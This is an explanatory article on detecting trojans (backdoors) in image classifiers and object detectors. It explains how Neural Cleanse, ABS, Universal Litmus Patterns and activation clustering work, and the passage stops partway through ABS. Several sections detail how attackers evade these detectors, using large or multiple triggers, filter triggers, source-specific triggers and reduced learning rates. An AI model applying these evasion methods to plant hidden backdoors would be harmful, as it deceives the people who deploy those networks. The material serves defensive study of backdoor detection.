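# Neural Cleanse, ABS, ULP, activation clustering and data-free detection: how the baseline trojan detectors work and where they are weak

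## What a trojan detector is given and what it must decide

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often millions) that training adjusts until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has put into such a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the network outputs a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target label; otherwise it classifies about as well as a clean network.

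Trojans are a practical concern because many people use networks that they did not train. Training is expensive, so users pay an outside firm to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Either way, they cannot check the history of the weights they receive. Researchers have published many trojan detectors and usually compare new ones with the same few older ones: Neural Cleanse, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), Universal Litmus Patterns and activation clustering for image classifiers, and Detector Cleanse for object detectors, which locate and label multiple objects in an image. These five methods need different inputs and do not all make the same decision.

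### How poisoned training data plants a trojan

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the recipe that much later work follows. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on copies of some training images, relabels those copies with the target label and adds them to the training set. In symbols, an image $x$ becomes

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

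where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern and the mask $m$ equals 1 at the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 everywhere else (values in between blend the two pictures). Training then runs as usual and minimises the total error over clean and poisoned examples together. The cheapest way to get that total down is to learn the ordinary task and, on top of it, the rule that this pattern means that label. This is data poisoning.

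In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) trained 450 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Half the networks were clean and half were trojaned. For the trojaned half, they put a 4×4 white patch, about 2% of the image, in the lower right corner of the zeros and relabelled those images as nines. On ordinary digits, the trojaned networks averaged 98.85% accuracy and the clean ones 99.02%, a difference of 17 mistakes in 10,000 digits. The trojaned networks' attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that a network assigns to the target label, was 99.92%.

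A user who tests such a network on ordinary held-out images will therefore see nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues had already found this with a trigger of one bright pixel. They tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a trojan, and sometimes lower. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their trojaned network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

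The poisoned share of the data can be small. Gu and colleagues succeeded on MNIST by poisoning 10% of it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a later attack on face recognition that used black-framed glasses as the trigger. Its success rate was above 90% with about one poisoned picture in 10,000.

Instead of poisoning the training data, an attacker can take a trained network, craft a trigger that strongly excites a few chosen neurons, and partly retrain the network so that this excitation leads to the target label. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls this neuron hijacking, and it requires no access to the original training data. A defender who unknowingly trained a network on poisoned data still has the poisoned samples and can inspect them, but if the attacker did the training, the defender has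 only the network.

### Patches, filters and the classes they act on

The white square on the zeros is a patch trigger, a fixed pattern that covers part of the picture. Other triggers add a faint fixed perturbation to the whole image. A trigger can also be an image filter. Liu and colleagues used two from Instagram: Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it into high-contrast black and white with a bluish tint. A filter changes each pixel in a way that depends on the picture, so there is no single pattern $\Delta$ for a defender to recover. This makes filters harder to detect by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to reconstruct an input pattern that pushes images to a given label.

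Triggers also differ in the classes they act on. A universal trigger sends inputs of every class to the target label, while a source-specific one works only on inputs of chosen classes. To make trojans source-specific, model builders in the US research programme TrojAI also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This forced the network to take account of both the patch and the object under it. In the MNIST example, only zeros carried the patch. That trojan is meant to be source-specific, but the networks never saw a patched seven labelled as a seven, so the patch could well work on other digits too.

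ABS and the basic form of Neural Cleanse assume a universal trigger. The Universal Litmus Patterns experiments used source-specific triggers, and activation clustering was designed for attacks with a source class and a target class. TrojAI also built triggers that work only at a certain place in the image or only in a certain colour, and it put up to four triggers into one model.

### Classifier output and object-detector output

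For each picture, a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. An object detector produces a list whose length varies with the picture. Each entry holds the coordinates of a rectangular box, a predicted class for the object inside it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A box counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box meets a threshold, often 0.5. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

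A trojan can act on such a list in more ways. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines four attacks: the trigger makes a non-existent object appear, changes the class of an object next to it, changes the class of every object in the picture, or makes an object vanish. TrojAI's builders added triggers that shift a box to the wrong place. When an object vanishes, the network does not assign it a target label, so a method that searches for a label that is suspiciously easy to reach has no obvious way to detect the trojan. Chan and colleagues add that the inversion methods of the time assumed one simple network, whereas many object detectors consist of several sub-networks.

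*BadDet+* (2026) reports a similar result for defences that try to remove a trojan. It tried two kinds of fine-tuning (further training), and attacks that change an object's class remained a significant threat in all but one case. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that defences designed for classification may not carry over to object detection.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

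Someone who has bought or downloaded a network wants to know, before using it, whether it is trojaned. Neural Cleanse, ABS and Universal Litmus Patterns each give one verdict for the whole network. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues also set out to identify the target label and reconstruct the trigger.

Activation clustering is used to decide whether a training set is poisoned and which samples are poisoned. It is meant for people who train a network on data from crowdworkers, customers or the open web. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume an attacker who can alter part of the data and its labels but cannot tamper with the training process or the finished model.

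The operator of a running system must decide quickly whether each incoming image carries a trigger. Detector Cleanse does this for object detectors, flagging individual images and marking the suspicious box while the detector is in use.

Guo and colleagues sort defences in much this way, into model level, training-dataset level and data level. Answering one question does not answer the others. A trojaned network may run for months before the attacker shows it a trigger, so the absence of alarms from an input-level detector in that time is not evidence that the network is clean. A network trained on clean data can still be trojaned if the firm that trained it altered the weights afterwards. Liu and colleagues similarly object that the older input-level methods assume the model is trojaned, and they consider it harder to find out whether it is.

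### What each method needs

| Method | What it judges | Access to the network | Clean images | Suspect training set | Collection of labelled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | a trained classifier | full, including weights | yes, correctly labelled | no | no |
| ABS | a trained classifier | full, including control of single neurons | yes, but one per class can be enough | no | no |
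| Universal Litmus Patterns | a trained classifier | logits only | no | no | yes, hundreds to thousands |
| Activation clustering | a training set | last hidden layer of a network trained on that set | no | yes | no |
| Detector Cleanse | one input image | boxes and class probabilities | a few cut-outs of clean objects | no | no |

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) trains a meta-classifier, which labels a whole network "clean" or "trojaned" based on its responses to a few artificial test images. Checking a new network therefore requires no real images. But the meta-classifier must learn from networks whose status is known. For MNIST, Kolouri and colleagues trained 900 clean and 900 trojaned networks, half of which they kept for testing. Building such a collection requires training data for the task, so the method still needs data, but at an earlier stage.

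Activation clustering, as Chen and colleagues designed it, requires the network's training set. It needs no trusted data, which was new at the time, but a user who has downloaded a network from a stranger does not have the training set and so cannot use the method.

### TrojAI, scores and baselines

Measuring a model-level detector requires many networks already known to be clean or trojaned. The TrojAI programme produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned, beginning with image classifiers and moving on to object detectors, language models and others. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to run the tests. (Hossain and Oates mistakenly credit the programme to DARPA, the defence research agency.) In each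 round, competing teams received a public training set of models and submitted software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A badly trained clean network may consistently misclassify some class, which can look like a trojan from outside. An adversarial example, an input altered after training to fool an untampered network, can also look like a trojan. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary adversarial changes from triggers because each change works on only one image, but universal adversarial patterns can fool a clean network on many images. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team therefore made its models as accurate, and as robust against adversarial examples, as it reasonably could.

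TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Suppose a detector gives a probability $p$ that a model is trojaned, and let $y$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The penalty for that model is

$$-\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

and the score is the average over all models, with lower being better. Answering 0.5 every time costs 0.69 per model. Answering 0.9 for a clean model costs 2.3, and answering 1.0 for a clean model costs an infinite amount. The teams soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent much effort on calibration, although their detectors were often right if one simply counted everything above 0.5 as "trojaned".

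The programme then switched to AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of trojaned models that a detector catches against the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, as the detection threshold is loosened. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

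AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.51 and every clean model 0.49 has a perfect AUROC but a cross-entropy of 0.67, hardly better than guessing. AUROC is probably the fairer summary of whether a method can distinguish trojaned from clean models, but the buyer of a single network also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which AUROC does not provide.

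A baseline is an existing method that researchers run on the same models as their own so that readers can judge whether the new method is an improvement. Hossain and Oates used Neural Cleanse, ABS, Universal Litmus Patterns and activation clustering as baselines for their MNIST networks, and Detector Cleanse for TrojAI's object detectors. They scored all of them by cross-entropy and AUROC. Both metrics require one number per model, but activation clustering flags training samples and Detector Cleanse flags incoming images. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule for converting those results into one number for the network, and the score depends partly on that rule.

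The name of a baseline can also refer to a modified method. Kolouri and colleagues compared their litmus patterns with their own simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which they called "Neural-Cleanse". It assumed the trigger's size was known, dropped the term that keeps the reconstructed trigger small, and searched over pairs of source and target classes.

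## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest trigger for each label

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving an image of a stop sign into the speed-limit region normally takes a large change spread over many pixels. But if a trojan makes the classifier assign the speed-limit label to any image containing a small yellow square, adding that square is enough. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for a label that every image can reach through the same unusually small change.

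Write $|T_t|$ for the size of a trigger that leads to label $t$, and $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to $t$. The method relies on

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

If the trigger works on every class, it is itself a change that sends every input to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse also assumes that clean labels need far larger changes, but this depends on the network and the attacker and can be false. Most known failures of Neural Cleanse occur when this assumption is false or when the search does not find the smallest change.

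### Reconstructing a trigger

The defender does not know the trigger or the target label, or even whether there is one. Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn as the suspected target and searches for the smallest pattern that leads there. It describes a candidate with the same formula that an attacker uses to stamp a real trigger:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

The defender has to find the mask $m$ and the pattern $\Delta$ that the attacker chose. Attackers usually use only mask values of 0 and 1, but Neural Cleanse also allows the values in between so that it can search by gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small steps. At a mask value of 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 under a white pattern (brightness 1) has a brightness of 0.6.

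For a candidate label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x\in X$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean images and $f$ is the network. The first term is the cross-entropy to the candidate label: for one image, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y_t$. It is small when the stamped images end up at that label. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. For a solid patch this equals the number of covered pixels, so a 4×4 square has a norm of 16.

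The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. If it is too large, the mask shrinks until the pattern no longer works, and if it is too small, the pattern works but covers too much of the image. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate label. They found that the exact percentage made little difference to detection. The resulting norm estimates how few pixels must change to send nearly every image to that label. The search needs the network's weights because it computes gradients through the network.

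The procedure then starts again with the next label. A ten-class network yields ten patterns and ten norms.

### The anomaly index

What remains is to decide whether one of the norms is suspiciously small. Let $n_1,\dots,n_N$ be the norms for the $N$ labels. Neural Cleanse takes their median, then the distance of each norm from that median, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of label $t$ is

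$$\mathrm{AI}_t = \frac{|\,n_t - \mathrm{median}(n)\,|}{1.4826\times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Unlike an ordinary standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes when one value is extreme. Neural Cleanse marks a label as a trojan's target if the label's index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median. It ignores unusually large norms because they belong to labels that are hard to reach.

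Suppose the ten norms are 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. Their median is 73.5. The distances from it are 61.5, 13.5, 8.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 11.5 and 16.5, and their median is 7.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives 11.1. The first label has an index of 61.5/11.1, or about 5.5, so Neural Cleanse classifies the network as trojaned.

Suppose the attacker uses a larger trigger, so that the first norm is 55 instead of 12. The median and the MAD do not change, but the index falls to 18.5/11.1, about 1.7, and the network passes. The target label is still the easiest one to reach, but with these nine clean labels, its norm has to fall to about 51 before the detector flags the network.

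Neural Cleanse always reports a two-class network as clean, for example one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the MAD is that same distance. The fraction therefore reduces to 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the norms are, which is too low to raise the alarm.

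Networks with very many classes have the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that the label has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But if the norms of clean labels were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would lie that far below the median by chance, or about 29 in a network with 1,283 labels.

### The six original networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They made four of the trojaned networks by data poisoning, one each for MNIST (digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), YouTube Face and PubFig (both faces). The trigger in these four was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% to 2% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the neuron-hijacking attack paper and had triggers that covered 7% of the image.

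All six trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The result held when the defenders had only half of the test images instead of the training set. The reconstructed triggers compare with the true ones as follows.

| Network | Labels | Norm of the true trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
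| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned networks, the reconstruction appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square. It was smaller because the search penalises unnecessary pixels. The paper calls the PubFig reconstruction slightly smaller, but its norm is less than a third of the original's. In the two hijacked networks, the reconstruction was in a different part of the image, looked different from the original trigger and had less than a sixth of its norm. Neuron hijacking evidently made these networks sensitive to a range of patterns, and the search found a much more compact one than the attacker's.

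This doesn't hurt detection, because a smaller norm stands out more, but it matters when the defender uses the reconstructed trigger to repair the network. Wang and colleagues tried switching off the neurons in Trojan Square that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. With 30% of the neurons off, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. Further training on correctly labeled images that carried the reconstructed trigger was much more effective, cutting the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

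The method also identified the target label in all six networks, but it wrongly flagged one clean label in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face. Although the chance rate above could account for 23 false flags among 1,283 labels, the clean version of the same network had none, so chance under a normal distribution is not a good description either. Poisoning may have made some other labels easier to reach, or the two training runs may have come out differently. Wang and colleagues do not regard the false flags as a problem, because those labels are easier to reach and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That is fair if the aim is to repair the network, but a defender who wants to know which label the attacker targeted in YouTube Face has 24 candidates.

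### Larger, multiple and source-specific triggers

The same paper includes attacks designed to break the method's assumptions. One replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, since a complicated pattern might be harder to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse still detected it in all four poisoned networks. Large triggers were more of a problem. On GTSRB, the reconstructed trigger grew along with the true one, and beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its norm could not be distinguished from those of the clean labels. The limit was about 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, because a network with more classes needs a larger change to push all images into one clean class, so a large trigger can still look small by comparison.

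An attacker can also plant several trojans, each with its own trigger and target label. The anomaly index assumes that most labels are clean, but it fails well before half of them are infected. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult with more than 8 of the 43 labels infected. The limits elsewhere were 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The ten-label example shows why. If five norms are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 and the other five are 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90, the median is 46.5. Every norm is far from that median, so the smallest has an index of only about 0.75, even though the two groups are easy to see in the list. On GTSRB, the reconstruction still worked, and every infected label had a smaller norm than every clean one. Only the final statistical step failed, so a defender could still catch the attack by inspecting the patterns by eye.

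Several triggers for a single label are less of a threat to detection, but they make repair harder. Wang and colleagues put nine white squares at different positions in GTSRB images, all leading to the same label. One round of detection and repair found and removed only one of them. After three rounds, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time.

A source-specific trigger works only on images of certain classes, but Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on images of every class, so the smallest pattern it finds may be unrelated to the trojan. Wang and colleagues suggest searching over each pair of source and target labels, using only images of the source class, and comparing the norms of the resulting patterns. This worked on an MNIST network with one infected pair. It multiplies the number of searches by roughly the number of labels, which is manageable for ten digits. They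 also mention a divide-and-conquer scheme that would reduce this factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they left its evaluation to future work.

### Cost

On YouTube Face, Neural Cleanse took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. At that speed, the search over pairs would take about nine months. Larger networks also take longer per label. A full analysis of the two hijacked face networks, with 2,622 labels each, would have taken up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a network of this kind to compare it with ABS, the run had not finished after 96 hours.

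Wang and colleagues save time by running the full search on only some of the labels. This works because the search finds a rough version of each pattern within a few iterations and spends most of its time refining it. They first run the search for all labels together and rank the labels by the norm of their patterns after each iteration. They stop once more than 50 of the 100 labels with the smallest norms stay the same from one iteration to the next, ten times in a row. They then run the full search on those top 100 labels and on another 100 picked at random, which they use to estimate the spread among clean labels.

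On YouTube Face, the short phase took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, so the whole check took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The anomaly index was almost unchanged (3.92, against 3.91 for the full search), and the number of falsely flagged labels fell from 23 to 9. The risk is that the infected label does not reach the top 100 before the short phase ends. In this experiment its rank settled after about 12 iterations, close to that point.

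### Natural features that act as triggers

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network classify images as "airplane". A planted trigger is one such pattern, and a picture of a wing may be another. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a yellow rectangle planted as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and produced a pattern that looked like a wing in the other 40%. For the label "deer", which had no planted trigger, it produced something like an antler.

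The outcome depended on the search's random starting point. Gradient descent stops when no small step improves the result, which can happen at either the rectangle or the wing. When it stops at the wing, the norm for "airplane" is close to the norms for the other labels, and Neural Cleanse misses the trojan. Running the search several times helps, but it multiplies the computation, and the defender has to decide how to interpret runs that disagree.

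Natural features can also cause false alarms if one clean class has a much stronger one than the rest. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such features in 56 networks that other people had trained normally and put online. They found 315, with at least one in every network. In a VGG16 network (a fairly simple deep classifier) with no planted trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection, to one class. The planted trigger in a poisoned ImageNet network that they show for comparison covered 4.6%.

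This weakens the assumption that clean labels need far larger changes than trojaned ones. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural triggers. That figure does not measure how often Neural Cleanse would raise a false alarm, because many of the 315 were filters, warps or patterns that vary from image to image, which Neural Cleanse does not search for.

Whether such an alarm counts as false depends partly on what the scanner is meant to find. Tao and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as well as a planted one, so a scanner should report both. A user who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the network needs to tell the two apart, but cannot do so from the size of the reconstructed pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern occurs in ordinary images of the class, as antlers do in pictures of deer, but they did not test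 the idea.

### How many images, and how large a trigger

Liu and colleagues also measured how often Neural Cleanse succeeds with its default settings, averaging five runs to even out the random starts. They counted a detection as successful if it flagged the true target label, even if it also flagged clean labels. Most of their triggers covered about 6% of the image. The patch figures below also include triggers that add a faint fixed perturbation.

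| Task and network | Patches, full training set | Patches, one image per class | Filters, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 60% | 27% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 73% | 7% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 73% | 7% | 17% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 60% | 22% | 33% |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 100% | 0% | not tested |

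Neural Cleanse does worse with one image per class than with the full training set because fewer images constrain the search less. A pattern that has to work on 50,000 varied images must be something like a real trigger or a strong natural feature. With only ten images, the search can find a small pattern for any label that happens to flip those ten, so the trigger norms for the clean labels shrink towards the norm for the trojaned one. One image per class is a hard test, but Liu and colleagues point out that many published networks come with no more than that.

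Changing the settings did not solve the problem. With one image per class, lowering the parameter that controls the weight on trigger size raised detection on VGG from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean networks that passed fell from 100% to 72%. Adding altered copies of the same images, which show no new subjects, raised detection on the two other network types tested but increased false alarms even more.

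The ABS paper's list of Neural Cleanse's limitations gives two different success rates on CIFAR-10 for triggers covering 6% of the image. The first, about 67%, matches the NiN network in the table. The second, 40%, comes from a separate test that varied the trigger size on a VGG19 network. In that test, Neural Cleanse caught every trojan with a trigger of up to 4%, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. The main comparison has 60% for VGG at about the same size, and the paper does not explain the gap. The borderline in these experiments therefore seems to have been 6%, where the success rate was between 40% and 73%, depending on the network and the test.

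That is much lower than the limits of 18% to 39% in the original paper. Liu and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent and write that the original paper also reported weaker performance above 6%, but its GTSRB test puts the limit at 19%. The number of labels cannot explain the difference, since MNIST has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse worked there on triggers of up to 18%. The type of network probably plays a part. Neural Cleanse always succeeded on only one GTSRB network in the table, LeNet, a small network that Liu and colleagues obtained from Wang and colleagues. It missed between a fifth and two fifths of the trojans on the three larger networks that Liu and colleagues trained themselves.

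Qiu and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained four large networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, once clean and once with a simple trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight cases, the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions as trojaned in two cases and judged both clean in the other five. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed patterns looked more like objects of the target class than like the trigger. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks form more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to recover. With one clean and one trojaned network per case, this is weak evidence for a general rule, but the method should work best on small triggers like this one.

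### Triggers that do not fit the formula

No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce a filter such as Gotham, so the search can at best find, by chance, another pattern that has a similar effect inside the network. The table's success rates for filters, from 17% to 33%, are based on only six filter-trojaned networks of each type, so 17% is a single network.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for more kinds of trigger, most of them taken from an earlier paper by other researchers. On four image collections, with false alarm rates of at most 5%, Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of networks with universal patch triggers and 68% to 100% of those with universal triggers blended faintly into the whole image. It detected 13% to 51% of networks with universal filters and 0% to 23% of those with source-specific patches. The low rate for source-specific patches is to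 be expected, because the search requires the pattern to work on every class. The good result for blended triggers is a little surprising because they cover the whole image, but a faint mask over many pixels can still have a small sum, and the search may also find a compact pattern that sets off the same trojan.

An attacker who controls the training can also make an ordinary patch harder to detect by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for the poisoned images only. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* and found that the target label stood out less as the rate fell. At one hundredth of the normal rate, about half of the trojaned CIFAR-10 networks had an anomaly index below 2. It is less clear how much an attacker would gain from such a network, because Jia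 and colleagues count a trojan as successful if the trigger works more often than random guessing, which is 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Repairs

Later inversion methods keep the basic idea and change the part that failed. TABOR tries to reduce wrong reconstructions and false alarms. Neural Cleanse penalises only the sum of the mask, so scattered pixels get the same penalty as a compact square with the same sum. As Jia and colleagues describe it, TABOR adds penalties for patterns that are large, scattered or not smooth, and for patterns that cover the important parts of the image. It then looks for an outlier with the same median-based statistic as Neural Cleanse. The added penalties are based on the assumption that real triggers look like geometric shapes or symbols in a corner. They should remove noise and patterns that cover the object, but would probably do less about an antler in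 a corner, which is also compact. An attacker who knows about the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it.

K-Arm, which Shen and colleagues published in 2021, saves time on networks with many classes. The shortcut in Neural Cleanse picks its 100 promising labels early and does not return to the others, apart from the random sample. K-Arm instead chooses repeatedly which label to optimise next. It treats the labels like the arms of a row of slot machines, as in the standard problem where a gambler must find the best machine without wasting money on the rest. It favours the labels whose candidate triggers look most promising so far, but chooses partly at random, so a label with a poor start can catch up. It does not help to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one, because a class with a strong natural feature also looks promising.

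DeBackdoor, the 2025 method from Popovic and colleagues, departs further from the original. It assumes that the defender can run the network but cannot see inside it, so there are no gradients to follow. The defender chooses a template, such as "patch" or "blended pattern", and the search starts with a random trigger of that type. Each step makes a small random change, for instance to a patch's colour, shape or position. The search keeps the change if the trigger works better, and sometimes even if it works worse, though it does this less often as the search goes on. This technique, called simulated annealing, is meant to help the search escape from places like the airplane wing, where every small change makes the trigger work less well.

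The attack success rate is too coarse to guide the search because it stays the same until another image flips to the target label. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version that also rises when the target label's probability increases relative to the other labels, even if no image flips. Batches of 32 clean images were enough, and a search of 10,000 steps took about a minute or less per label.

DeBackdoor limits the size of the trigger in advance and classifies the network as trojaned if any label's best trigger scores above 95%, instead of looking for an outlier among the labels. It can therefore handle two-class networks and networks with many infected labels, at least in principle. It can also look for source-specific triggers by restricting the images to one source class. On the same four collections, it detected 96% to 100% of universal filters and 88% to 100% of source-specific patches, with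 false alarm rates of at most 4%.

These results depend on having a suitable template. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which can miss a kind of attack that is not yet in its database. The method also no longer compares labels, so only the size limit can exclude natural triggers. On MNIST, where some planted patches measured 10×10 pixels, the search had to allow patches large enough to rewrite a digit. It then found effective triggers in clean networks too, mostly in the middle of the image where the digit is. Whenever it identified the wrong target label, that label was "8", which is easy to make out of other digits. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean ImageNet network covered 0.9% of the image and worked on 93.82% of images, just short of the 95% at which DeBackdoor would classify the network as trojaned.

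## ABS: stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, changes the activation of one neuron at a time to find neurons that can force a particular label, then tries to reconstruct a trigger. The name refers to electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique for studying what parts of a brain do by applying a current to them. Neural Cleanse, published earlier that year, starts from a label and searches for a small pattern that leads to it, so it sometimes finds an antler or a wing instead of the trigger.

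A neuron in a typical image classifier multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The stamped pictures in a poisoned training set usually differ from their clean originals only by the trigger, so the classifier tends to learn the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues expect one neuron or a small group to represent this feature, and call these compromised neurons.

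ABS also assumes that setting a compromised neuron to the right value will produce the target label for any image. The inputs that a clean network classifies as cars probably lie in scattered, limited regions of the input space. A universal trigger sends every input to the target label, so the region it creates must cut across the whole space. If this assumption holds, one clean image per label is enough to find the compromised neuron.

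### The neuron stimulation function

ABS runs the network on a clean image and records all the activations. It then picks a neuron, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values, and replaces the chosen neuron's activation with a variable $x$. The output for label $t$ as a function of $x$ is the neuron stimulation function, $Z_t(x)$. Each combination of neuron, label and image has its own function.

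Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two labels, airplane and car, and two neurons, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in one layer. On a clean picture of an airplane, the activation of $\alpha$ is 20 and that of $\beta$ is 0. ABS leaves $\beta$ at 0 and varies $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ reaches about 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the network classifies the picture as a car. Varying $\beta$ produces no such jump.

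The exact shape of the function follows from the arithmetic of the layers. A neuron $\gamma$ in the next layer computes

$$f_\gamma(x) = \max\big(0,\; w_{\alpha\gamma}\,x + w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta + b_\gamma\big)$$

where the $w$ are weights, $b_\gamma$ is the bias and $v_\beta$ is the fixed activation of $\beta$. Only $x$ varies. If $w_{\alpha\gamma}$ is positive, the result is zero up to the turning point

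$$x_1 = -\,\frac{w_{\beta\gamma}\,v_\beta + b_\gamma}{w_{\alpha\gamma}}$$

and a rising straight line after it. Neurons in the layer after that add up several such functions. Between two neighbouring turning points each of them is a straight line, so their weighted sum is one too, and cutting off negative values can add at most one more bend in that interval. The function therefore consists of straight pieces all the way to the output.

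A few pieces are enough to make a sharp peak. With invented weights, three neurons that have turning points at 60, 70 and 80 could give

$$Z_{\text{car}}(x) = 0.1 + 0.11\max(0,x-60) - 0.22\max(0,x-70) + 0.11\max(0,x-80)$$

This stays at 0.1 up to $x=60$, climbs to 1.2 at 70, and is back at 0.1 from 80 onwards.

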